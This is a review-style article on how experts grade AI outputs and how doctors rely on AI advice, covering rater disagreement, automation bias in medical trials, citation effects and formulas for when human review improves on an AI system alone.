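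Specialty seems a likely source of pattern noise, since a cardiologist may notice things in a heart case that a dermatologist would not. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed more or less when they graded cases in their own specialty, but their test was weak. The data do not include the physicians' specialties, so they had an LLM assign a specialty to each conversation and assumed that each physician's specialty was the one that came up most often among the cases they graded. On average, that specialty made up only 42% of a physician's cases, so the guess must often have been wrong. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that they could have missed a real effect. Even a good test of this kind would measure agreement, so it could miss a specialist who is right when everyone else is wrong.

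### Agreement depends on the task

Engineers agree much more closely than physicians when the problem has a calculable answer. For *ENGTRACE*, a test of engineering problems, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts label 300 LLM responses, with three experts on each. Their kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was 0.97 for whether the final answer was correct and 0.78 for whether each step was correct. The final answer is usually a number that either matches or doesn't, while judging a step means deciding whether it is an unusual but valid route, a harmless shortcut or a mistake.

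The engineers also relabelled a few responses without seeing their earlier labels, and each engineer's two sets of labels agreed at a kappa of 0.83. They were only slightly more consistent with themselves than with one another. The two kappas aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the disagreement about steps came from each engineer's judgment varying from one occasion to the next.

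Two experts can agree well on one question about an AI output and barely at all on another. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (Thomas, Shum and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to score other models' answers about shipping hazardous cargo, and asked two dangerous-goods experts to check 100 of its scores. The experts' agreement (kappa) was 0.79 when they rated, from 1 to 5, how far they accepted the score, but 0.12 when they classified the LLM's explanation for the score as precise, plausible or incorrect.

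Part of that gap comes from the statistics. For the 1-to-5 ratings, Thomas and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses. Such a measure can be high even when experts seldom give the same mark. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, Hallmen and André (2026) report agreement of about 0.8 between experts who rated students' practice consultations about vaccination, although pairs of experts gave exactly the same mark less than half the time. The measure used for the classification of explanations gave no credit for near misses. Each dangerous-goods expert also called about three-quarters of the explanations precise, so they would have agreed 61% of the time by chance, and they actually agreed only 66% of the time. That is still poor agreement for a question with three possible answers, and "precise"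 and "plausible" are probably too close in meaning for two people to separate reliably without more guidance.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) shows that two accurate measures of agreement can differ widely on the same data. Three medical experts answered the same questions about each of 24 papers on whether a virus related to one that causes tumours in mice causes breast cancer in people. The researchers then compared LLMs' answers with the experts'. On the multiple-choice questions, the experts reached consensus 92% of the time, but their agreement as measured by alpha was 0.34.

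"Consensus" here meant that at least two of the three experts chose the same option, which is easy to achieve. On a yes-or-no question, at least two of three people always agree. With four options, three people choosing at random would reach consensus 62.5% of the time. The researchers designed their own measures instead of relying on alpha because a single differing answer among three affected it so much. Their objection is reasonable, since the experts directly contradicted one another in only 1.2% of cases, and most of the other disagreements were about how to interpret the evidence. But alpha can allow for mild disagreements if researchers define which ones are mild, and a value of 0.34 is a reason not to treat any one expert's answers as the standard.

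The form of the question also affected agreement. When the experts could tick several options, they usually failed to agree at all, and sometimes chose opposite descriptions of the same paper's methods. The researchers concluded that the format had confused people, so they left those questions out of their comparison.

### Reducing disagreement, and what it costs

The HealthBench results suggest that physicians would agree more often if missing details were filled in. Borgohain and Mariathas play this down because the labels for uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. But that figure measures how well the labels predict disagreement in individual cases, and the effect on the overall rate could be larger. About 40% of the labelled cases had missing or ambiguous information. If disagreement on those cases fell to the level of the clear ones, the overall rate would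 drop from about 19% to 13%. This assumes that the missing information causes the disagreement, which nobody has tested by completing the same cases and having physicians grade them again.

Real patients leave things out, and a good medical response asks about them. A test that uses only complete cases can't measure whether an AI system does this. It may be better to leave a case incomplete and state in the criterion whether the response should ask for the missing information.

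In blind relabelling, experts label some outputs a second time, without seeing their first answers, to measure occasion noise. Gull and colleagues asked each engineer to relabel seven responses. Relabelling takes time that experts could have spent on new outputs, and it doesn't reduce disagreement by itself, but it shows how much agreement is realistic. If physicians match their own earlier verdicts only 80% of the time, it makes little sense to demand that they match one another's 95% of the time.

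In adjudication, experts review the disputed outputs and settle on one answer. The engineers in the EngTrace study gave written reasons for 1,042 labels that marked a step as incorrect, then adjudicated 255 steps they had disagreed on, again without seeing who had said what. They checked the 150 templates that generate the problems even more carefully, because a mistake in a template would recur in every problem made from it. All three experts in a branch of engineering had to approve each template, and reaching that agreement took six rounds.

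Gull and colleagues also planted defects among the templates for the experts to find during their review. Every expert rejected all four defects in their branch. Planted defects are useful because they test whether experts are right, not only whether they agree. They work best in fields where someone can create an indisputable error.

Adjudication produces a single answer, but the final labels no longer show that anyone objected. The person who breaks the tie can also end up setting the standard. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians labelled 50 AI answers and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47. The study's author labelled the same answers and agreed with one of the clinicians on 47 of the 50. A majority vote among the three would have largely reproduced the author's opinions, so the study used the two clinicians' labels as its main reference.

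Researchers can also keep every verdict and report the spread. A developer could then distinguish an answer that all the physicians rejected from one that a third of them would have accepted. This requires many more reviewers per case. Over 94% of the HealthBench cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements are one against one, and no one can tell whether the dissenting view is common or unusual. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations to estimate how many ratings it takes to tell two models apart when the comparison accounts for the spread of opinion. On one common measure of error, the simulations required at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items. At that rate, all 60,896 HealthBench judgements would cover about 2,400 cases instead of 29,511.

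### Error or information?

Most of these remedies treat disagreement as error, and there is a good argument for doing so. Whether an AI system's advice to a patient passes review shouldn't depend on which doctor is on duty. When one pathologist gives the same biopsy two different diagnoses, the difference doesn't come from competing schools of thought. The HealthBench results also support this view. Disagreement was no more common where the medicine was unsettled, although it should have been if it came mainly from reasonable differences of medical opinion.

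Jafari and colleagues argue the opposite for mental health. They interviewed their three psychiatrists after the ratings and found that each had a consistent approach. One first checked whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly generous if it couldn't. Another gave most weight to whether the person would go on to seek help, because a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. The strictest cared most about cultural context, and gave high marks for stating limits only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. When the most lenient psychiatrist gave a response 4 for stating limits, the strictest gave it 2 in 96% of cases, and averaging those scores gives a 3 that neither would defend.

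These interviews are persuasive about that one scale but less so about disagreement in general. Only one psychiatrist took each approach, so nobody can tell whether the differences came from clinical philosophy or personal habit. The psychiatrists also explained their choices afterwards, when people can usually find a principle that fits what they did.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar subject and had a very different result. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.77. Many of the simulated users were at risk of suicide. The clinicians' form had 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts. It also dealt with the issue that had divided the psychiatrists. Under the rubric, a chatbot that fails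 to remind users that it is an AI is "suboptimal" but has low potential for harm, so the clinicians only had to notice whether the reminder was there, not decide how much it mattered.

The clinicians had other advantages. All six worked for Spring Health, the company where the researchers developed the test, and they received training beforehand and feedback between batches. By contrast, Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different outlooks and gave them one 90-minute session to calibrate their ratings, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the form itself. The people who wrote the rubric had also settled the underlying dispute in advance, and the strictest psychiatrist might well think they settled it wrongly, so the higher agreement doesn't mean that the dispute went away.

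Whether to remove a disagreement or keep it depends on where it comes from. Researchers can find out by combining two of the remedies: having experts judge the same output twice and asking for their reasons. An expert who reverses a verdict on a second reading has probably made a slip. One who repeats the verdict and can give a reason for it is applying a standard that others should know about, even if they reject it. The HealthBench data contain neither repeated verdicts nor reasons, and the psychiatrists gave reasons but rated each response only once. Gull and colleagues collected both, but in engineering, where most of the questions have one right answer.

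## How often doctors accept wrong AI answers

Experts who mark AI outputs for a study know that their job is to find faults, but a doctor who consults an AI system at work is trying to decide about a patient and may see the system's answer before reaching a view. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking, matters most in this situation. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors who used computerised decision aids, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

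Automation bias can lead a doctor to follow a wrong suggestion, or to overlook something because the system didn't flag it. Most experiments measure only the first mistake, but the second may be just as serious. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors.

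### Two measures of reliance

Following an AI system is not a fault in itself, because the advice is often right. Appropriate reliance means adopting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers record the doctor's own answer, show the AI's answer, and then let the doctor keep or change the original. They can then calculate two shares:

- Errors corrected: of the cases where the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the doctor switched to the AI's answer.
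- Right answers kept: of the cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the doctor did not give way.

Researchers use "relative AI reliance" to mean the share of a doctor's initial errors that the doctor corrects after seeing a right answer from the AI. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of initially right answers that the doctor keeps after seeing a wrong answer from the AI. A doctor who always copies the AI scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and a doctor who always ignores it does the reverse. Ideally, both shares would be 100%.

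Many studies report harmful switches, in which a doctor abandons a right answer for the AI's wrong one, as a share of all decisions. That share depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose doctors who would get every case right alone switch to the AI's answer in half of the cases where it is wrong. Harmful switches then make up 10% of their decisions if the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, but only 1% if it is wrong in 2% of cases, even though the doctors are just as easy to mislead.

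### The mammography experiment

The best-known early figures come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image appeared with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

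When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time (79.7% for the inexperienced, 81.3% for the moderately experienced and 82.3% for the most experienced). When the suggestion was wrong, experience helped more, but even the most experienced radiologists were correct only 45.5% of the time, compared with 24.8% for the moderately experienced and 19.8% for the inexperienced.

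These figures compare different mammograms, not the same ones read with and without a suggestion, so they don't measure how many correct answers the radiologists abandoned. Sánchez also points out that the readings had no clinical consequences and that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. He therefore treats the experiment as proof that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not as an estimate of how often it does so in practice.

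A smaller study found that experience gave much more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries), and the AI sometimes marked a harmless feature as one. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Each group had so few readers that the difference from the mammography result could easily be chance. Experts may also find a false aneurysm easier to dismiss than a wrong rating on a scale.

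Wrong advice may mislead doctors whether it comes from an AI system or a person. Sánchez cites an experiment that gave doctors the same incorrect advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Physicians trained to use AI

An obvious remedy is to teach doctors how AI systems fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had such training. Their 20-hour course covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In the trial, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, alongside their usual resources.

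Half of the physicians could consult the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians scored each participant's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the participant was in. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group named the right diagnosis as its top choice in 90.5% of cases and the second group did so in 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

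These averages cover all six cases, three of which had sound advice in both groups. If the planted errors affected only the other three, the unadjusted gap on those cases was about 23 points, twice the overall gap of 11.6.

The errors did damage despite the course and the physicians' freedom to ignore the model. But as Sánchez notes, every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The trial also had no group that worked without AI. The gap therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of the help that good advice would have given. Some physicians who got a case wrong after seeing flawed advice might also have got it wrong alone.

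### CORA: answers with citations

Researchers have to record doctors' own answers before they see the AI's to find out which right answers they give up. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system for skin disease that shows the passages it used from guidelines and a textbook. It ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a clinic could host on its own computers. Much stronger models have come out since.

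In the study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, marked whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their original answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with CORA than without it.

| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA |
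|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 |

Physicians first got 215 decisions wrong. CORA was right in 171 of these, and the physicians corrected 110 of those 171 (64.3%). CORA was wrong in 48 of the decisions that physicians first got right, and they kept their own answer in 31 of those 48 (64.6%). By these two measures, the physicians were neither copying CORA nor ignoring it.

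Physicians who changed a right answer to a wrong one, however, mostly did so because they followed CORA. CORA had given a wrong answer in 17 of these 23 decisions. In the other six, it had agreed with the physician's right answer, so these changes were probably slips or misreadings of a passage. In the 44 cases where both CORA and the physician were wrong at first, no physician ended up with the right answer, even after seeing the sources.

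### Why citations both help and mislead

The averages hide a large difference between answers that seemed to have support and answers that did not. Chanda and colleagues split the decisions by whether the physician had marked at least one passage as supporting CORA's answer:

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Own errors corrected when CORA was right | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
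| Own right answers kept when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians corrected more than twice as large a share of their errors when a citation seemed supportive. But they also gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 such cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no citation seemed supportive.

Both effects come from physicians' reasonable habit of treating a supportive passage as evidence when they disagree with CORA. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found support for its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. In the table's cases where a citation seemed supportive and CORA and the physician gave different answers, only one of which was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 (84%), so switching to its answer was usually the better choice.

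A passage can concern the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct. Suppose a question asks which of two creams to try first for a skin condition, and CORA picks the wrong one. A passage stating that this cream works for the condition would be true and relevant, but it wouldn't show which cream to try first. A physician who takes it as proof would be misled despite having checked the source. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

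The study can't prove that the citations caused the physicians to change their minds. They judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician whom the answer had already persuaded may have been more willing to find support for it. The physicians were told to judge support separately from correctness, but people can't always do that. The key counts are also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% is wide, from 17.2% to 52.6%. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which citations raised people's stated trust in LLM answers even when the citations were random, which makes a causal effect more plausible. However, its participants were not experts, and it measured their trust rather than their decisions.

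Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle the matter. It would present right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that contradict them, passages that only match the topic, or no passages.

### Two pathology studies with much lower figures

Two studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, report that AI misled them far less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate in view. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum percentage of tumour cells that one genetic test needs to be reliable.

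Of the 560 estimates that the experts made with AI, 38 (about 7%) were harmful switches and 29 were helpful ones. Rosbach and colleagues describe the harmful switches as automation bias "in its purest form" and note that an earlier review of other medical fields found rates of 6–11%. On average, the AI still brought the experts' estimates closer to the true percentages.

The 7% is a share of all estimates, including the many for which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the line for a quarter of the estimates, for example, the 38 switches would be 27% of those. But some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 24% one week might estimate 27% two weeks later without any advice, and the study had no second unaided round to measure how often this happens.

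Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, report an even lower rate of harmful switches: 12 in 5,264 pairs of readings, or 0.2%. In their randomised trial, eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases both with and without an AI system, at least four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it.

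The AI was wrong on 15 difficult cases that all eight pathologists read, which made up only 120 of the 5,264 readings. The final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake in 93 of those 120 readings (77.5%). This percentage overstates the AI's influence, because in 81 of the 93 readings the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI.

Guo and colleagues' counts are detailed enough to work out the two measures of reliance. When the AI was wrong, pathologists kept 22 of the 34 diagnoses that they had got right alone. When it was right, they corrected 473 of their 797 errors and left 324 uncorrected (the next section deals with doctors who ignore good advice). The table compares these figures with CORA's:

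| | Chanda and colleagues (skin) | Guo and colleagues (lung) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in which the AI was wrong | 92 of 736 (12.5%) | 120 of 5,264 (2.3%) |
| Harmful switches, as a share of all decisions | 17 of 736 (2.3%) | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) |
| Own right answers kept when the AI was wrong | 31 of 48 (65%) | 22 of 34 (65%) |
| Own errors corrected when the AI was right | 110 of 171 (64%) | 473 of 797 (59%) |
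| Final answer right when the AI was wrong | 31 of 92 (34%) | 26 of 120 (22%) |

Harmful switches were about ten times as common in the skin study, but doctors in both studies kept about two-thirds of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. The match is partly luck, since the counts are so small that a few different decisions would noticeably change either percentage. Still, these results don't suggest that the lung pathologists were much harder to mislead. They made few harmful switches mainly because their AI was more accurate.

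Diagnoses in the trial also varied without any misleading advice. Of the 32 diagnoses that were right without the AI and wrong with it, the AI had suggested the right diagnosis in 20.

### Planted errors, vignettes and time pressure

Besides error rates, case difficulty helps explain the differences between these studies. Researchers who plant errors can put them in cases that doctors would normally get right, whereas a real AI system is more likely to fail on hard cases. In the lung trial, pathologists working alone were right in 83.2% of all readings but in only 34 of the 120 readings (28%) where the AI was wrong. Real errors like these cause fewer harmful switches than planted ones because the doctor often didn't have the right answer to begin with.

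For anyone who relies on a doctor to catch the errors, the last row of the table is the better guide. About two-thirds of CORA's wrong answers and over three-quarters of the lung system's ended in a wrong final answer. The doctors might have given many of these wrong answers without the AI, but their review did not stop the errors.

Frequent errors can also make people more careful. Someone who notices that three of the first six recommendations are wrong may check the rest carefully, while someone who has seen a hundred correct answers in a row may stop checking. If so, experiments with many planted errors could understate how readily doctors accept rare ones. The mammography researchers partly avoided this problem by starting with ten correct suggestions.

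Most of these studies also used written cases or stored images with no patient waiting, so doctors in practice may accept wrong answers more or less often than the studies found. A doctor with a real patient has more reason to be careful and can ask another question, order a test or call a colleague, whereas CORA's physicians had instructions not to consult anyone or anything else. But a doctor in a clinic also has interruptions and a queue, and probably won't rate every cited passage before deciding, which CORA's physicians had to do.

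Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure by giving the experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Harmful switches were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 estimates each. With the countdown, the estimates in those switches were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. The experts also moved further towards the AI's figure under the countdown. The difference in error size is tentative because there were only 19 switches in each condition, and a countdown does not closely reproduce the pressure of a day with too many cases. Doctors can also be misled without being rushed, as in the trial with planted errors, where the physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case.

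How hard an answer is to check may matter as much as the time available. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify independently. This could help explain the low scores in the mammography experiment, since a radiologist can't look up the correct BI-RADS rating for an image.

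### Explanations and warnings

Evidence is mixed on whether an AI system's explanations help doctors notice when it is wrong. In a study reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, predictions from a deliberately biased AI model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When the model also explained its predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

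Written explanations may work better. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists received GPT-4's advice, with its own errors left in, as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a step-by-step argument. The step-by-step argument helped them find and correct the model's mistakes. A doctor can check an argument against the facts of the case more easily than a diagnosis given without reasons. But a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis can also persuade doctors, as a citation can.

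Another approach is to warn the doctor about particular answers. In June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues reported a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six written cases with recommendations from the LLM GPT-5.1. The researchers again planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw the model's accuracy on standard medical tests and a percentage rating for each recommendation, with a red, orange or green light.

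The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. They received both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. This trial and the first one used different models and compared different things, so the 7.6-point gain can't be used to estimate how much of the first trial's 14.0-point loss the cues would undo.

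The warnings also came from LLMs. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in a recommendation, and the system averaged the three ratings. The light was red if the average was below the model's usual accuracy on medical tests, green if all three ratings were 100%, and orange otherwise. For example, if the usual accuracy was 80%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and produce an orange light.

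A red light on sound advice might lead a doctor to reject it, and a green light on a dangerous recommendation might leave the doctor with no reason to check it. The designers kept a general safety warning on the screen even when the light was green. The 7.6-point figure averages all six cases, so it doesn't show how physicians did when the light was misleading. CORA's physicians faced a similar problem when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, and they usually accepted the answer.

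Planted errors probably also make the warnings look more reliable than they would be in practice. A model that can solve the case has a good chance of noticing a mistake the researchers inserted. But when an LLM makes its own mistake, other LLMs may well make the same one, and in this trial one of the three models that rated the advice had also written it. A fairer test would keep the model's natural errors and report how many doctors accepted a wrong answer under each colour of light.

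## Whether an expert's review improves on the AI alone

In the lung trial by Guo and colleagues, pathologists did better with the AI than without it, but their final diagnoses were right in 91.7% of readings, compared with 97.7% for the AI alone. Comparing doctors with and without AI would not reveal this gap, so judging whether expert review is worthwhile also requires measuring the AI's accuracy on its own.

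### When review helps

Suppose an AI system is right with probability *a*. A reviewer turns a share *c* of its wrong outputs into right ones, but also spoils a share *f* of its right outputs. The right outputs that survive review make up a(1 − f) of the total, and the corrected ones add (1 − a)c, so:

final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Without review, accuracy would be a. Subtracting a from the formula leaves (1 − a)c − af, which means that review helps only if:

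(1 − a)c > af

As the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. The table follows one reviewer, who corrects half of the wrong outputs and spoils 5% of the right ones, through three levels of AI accuracy:

| AI alone | Gain from corrections | Loss from spoiled answers | After review | Highest f at which review still helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 points | 3.5 points | 81.5% | 21.4% |
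| 90% | 5 points | 4.5 points | 90.5% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 2.5 points | 4.75 points | 92.75% | 2.6% |

The reviewer raises the weakest system's accuracy by 11.5 points and the middle one's by half a point, but lowers the best one's by 2.25 points. Review improves on the weakest system only if the reviewer spoils fewer than about one in five of its right answers, and for the best system the limit is about one in 38. *c* probably also falls as systems improve, because the errors that remain tend to be in cases that people also find hard.

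The formula weights all errors equally, though they seldom do equal harm. If an AI error that gets through does *k* times as much harm as an error the reviewer introduces, review helps when k(1 − a)c > af. In the bottom row of the table, review helps once k is above 1.9. A reviewer who stops half of the dangerous doses but sometimes strikes out a harmless reminder is therefore well worth having, even if the total number of errors rises.

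### The cost of ignoring good advice

The skin study by Chanda and colleagues and the lung trial both reported enough detail to work out every term:

| | Skin | Lung |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone right (a) | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| Wrong AI answers put right (c) | 31 of 92 (34%) | 26 of 120 (22%) |
| Right AI answers spoiled (f) | 67 of 644 (10.4%) | 344 of 5,144 (6.7%) |
| Highest f at which review still helps | 4.8% | 0.5% |
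| Doctors' final accuracy | 82.6% | 91.7% |

In both studies, the doctors would have done better on average by copying the AI. When the AI was right and the doctor's final answer was wrong, the doctor had usually started with a wrong answer and kept it after seeing the AI's. This happened in 61 of 67 such cases in the skin study and 324 of 344 in the lung trial. In these studies, rejecting the AI's correct answers reduced accuracy far more than automation bias (accepting its wrong ones), though automation bias gets more attention.

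The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors. They were making their own diagnoses while seeing an AI's opinion, and a reviewer whose only job is to look for a reason to reject the AI's answer might override it less often. The doctors also couldn't know beforehand how accurate the AI would be on these cases. Still, a pathologist who could change only one right answer in 200 to a wrong one would have to defer to the AI almost every time they disagreed, and would then catch few of its mistakes.

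### Evidence from 106 experiments

Experiments in other kinds of work show a similar loss. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the people or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

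The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so most of the experiments resemble expert review in that respect, but many participants were students or paid online workers.

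One set of experiments in the collection allows an unusually clean comparison between tasks because the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy (73%) were the same for each. Participants spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Participants classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, 17 points above the AI alone. The AI was wrong on 27% of the bird pictures, so participants must have corrected at least 63% of its errors.

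Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This would explain why the people classifying birds did so well. It would also mean that experts lose much of their value as reviewers once an AI system outperforms them, and that they might not notice when this happens.

"The better of the two" is a demanding standard, because the researchers could identify the better one after seeing the results, while a hospital has to choose beforehand. But combinations of people and newer AI still fall short of it. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) reported a second analysis, which covers 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers made small checks. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 and fell 0.35 short of the better partner. The second figure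 comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few of the experiments had tested the AI alone.

Both analyses give weak evidence that dividing the work is better than having a person and an AI each make the whole decision. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance, too few to show a reliable benefit. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did significantly better, but these experiments may have differed from the others in other ways.

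### Should the doctor or the AI go first?

In late 2023, in one of the early medical trials, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). Physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only conventional resources. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, although the interval was wide (2 to 30).

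A later trial by Goh's group covered decisions about treatment and other care. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that physicians scored higher with GPT-4 than without it but took longer, and that they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

The first result may have occurred because the physicians had not learned how to use the model. About a third had never used generative AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, therefore built a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working with a doctor. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then produced a table showing where they agreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. The trial had 70 physicians and used the same cases and scoring as the first one. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the rest answered first and then decided whether to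 change anything.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Neither group that used the AI had significantly different results from the AI alone. The trial therefore shows that the AI helped the physicians, but gives no sign that they improved on its answers.

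The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This seems to favour letting the AI go first, despite the risk that its answer will sway the doctor, but the doctor-first order had a flaw that a designer could probably fix. Physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not.

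The AI did this even though it had been instructed to disregard the doctor's answers. A second opinion that copies the first is of little use, so a fairer test of having the doctor go first would have the AI finish its own analysis before it received the doctor's.

Even with this flaw, physicians who answered first usually improved their answers when they changed them. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

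### Good recommendations that doctors left out

The physician trial that Wu and colleagues ran with their NOHARM benchmark used a much stronger model. They recruited 101 American generalist physicians and gave each of them six cases, two under each of three conditions:

- conventional resources, such as internet searches and medical reference sites, but no AI;
- a chat window with GPT-5.4;
- any resource the physician liked, including commercial medical AI tools.

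The physicians wrote a management plan for each case. Wu and colleagues scored the 606 plans with the same rubric and severity weights they had used for the AI systems.

Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources alone. However, physicians with access to AI still scored below many of the AI systems working alone, including the leading general-purpose models. One reason is that they made little use of it. Only 72 of the 101 physicians ever sent GPT-5.4 a message, and those who consulted it on a case sent an average of 1.8 messages. The gap between plans written with and without AI was wider when Wu and colleagues grouped plans by whether physicians had actually used it. But physicians chose when to use it, so differences in skill or case difficulty may explain part of that gap.

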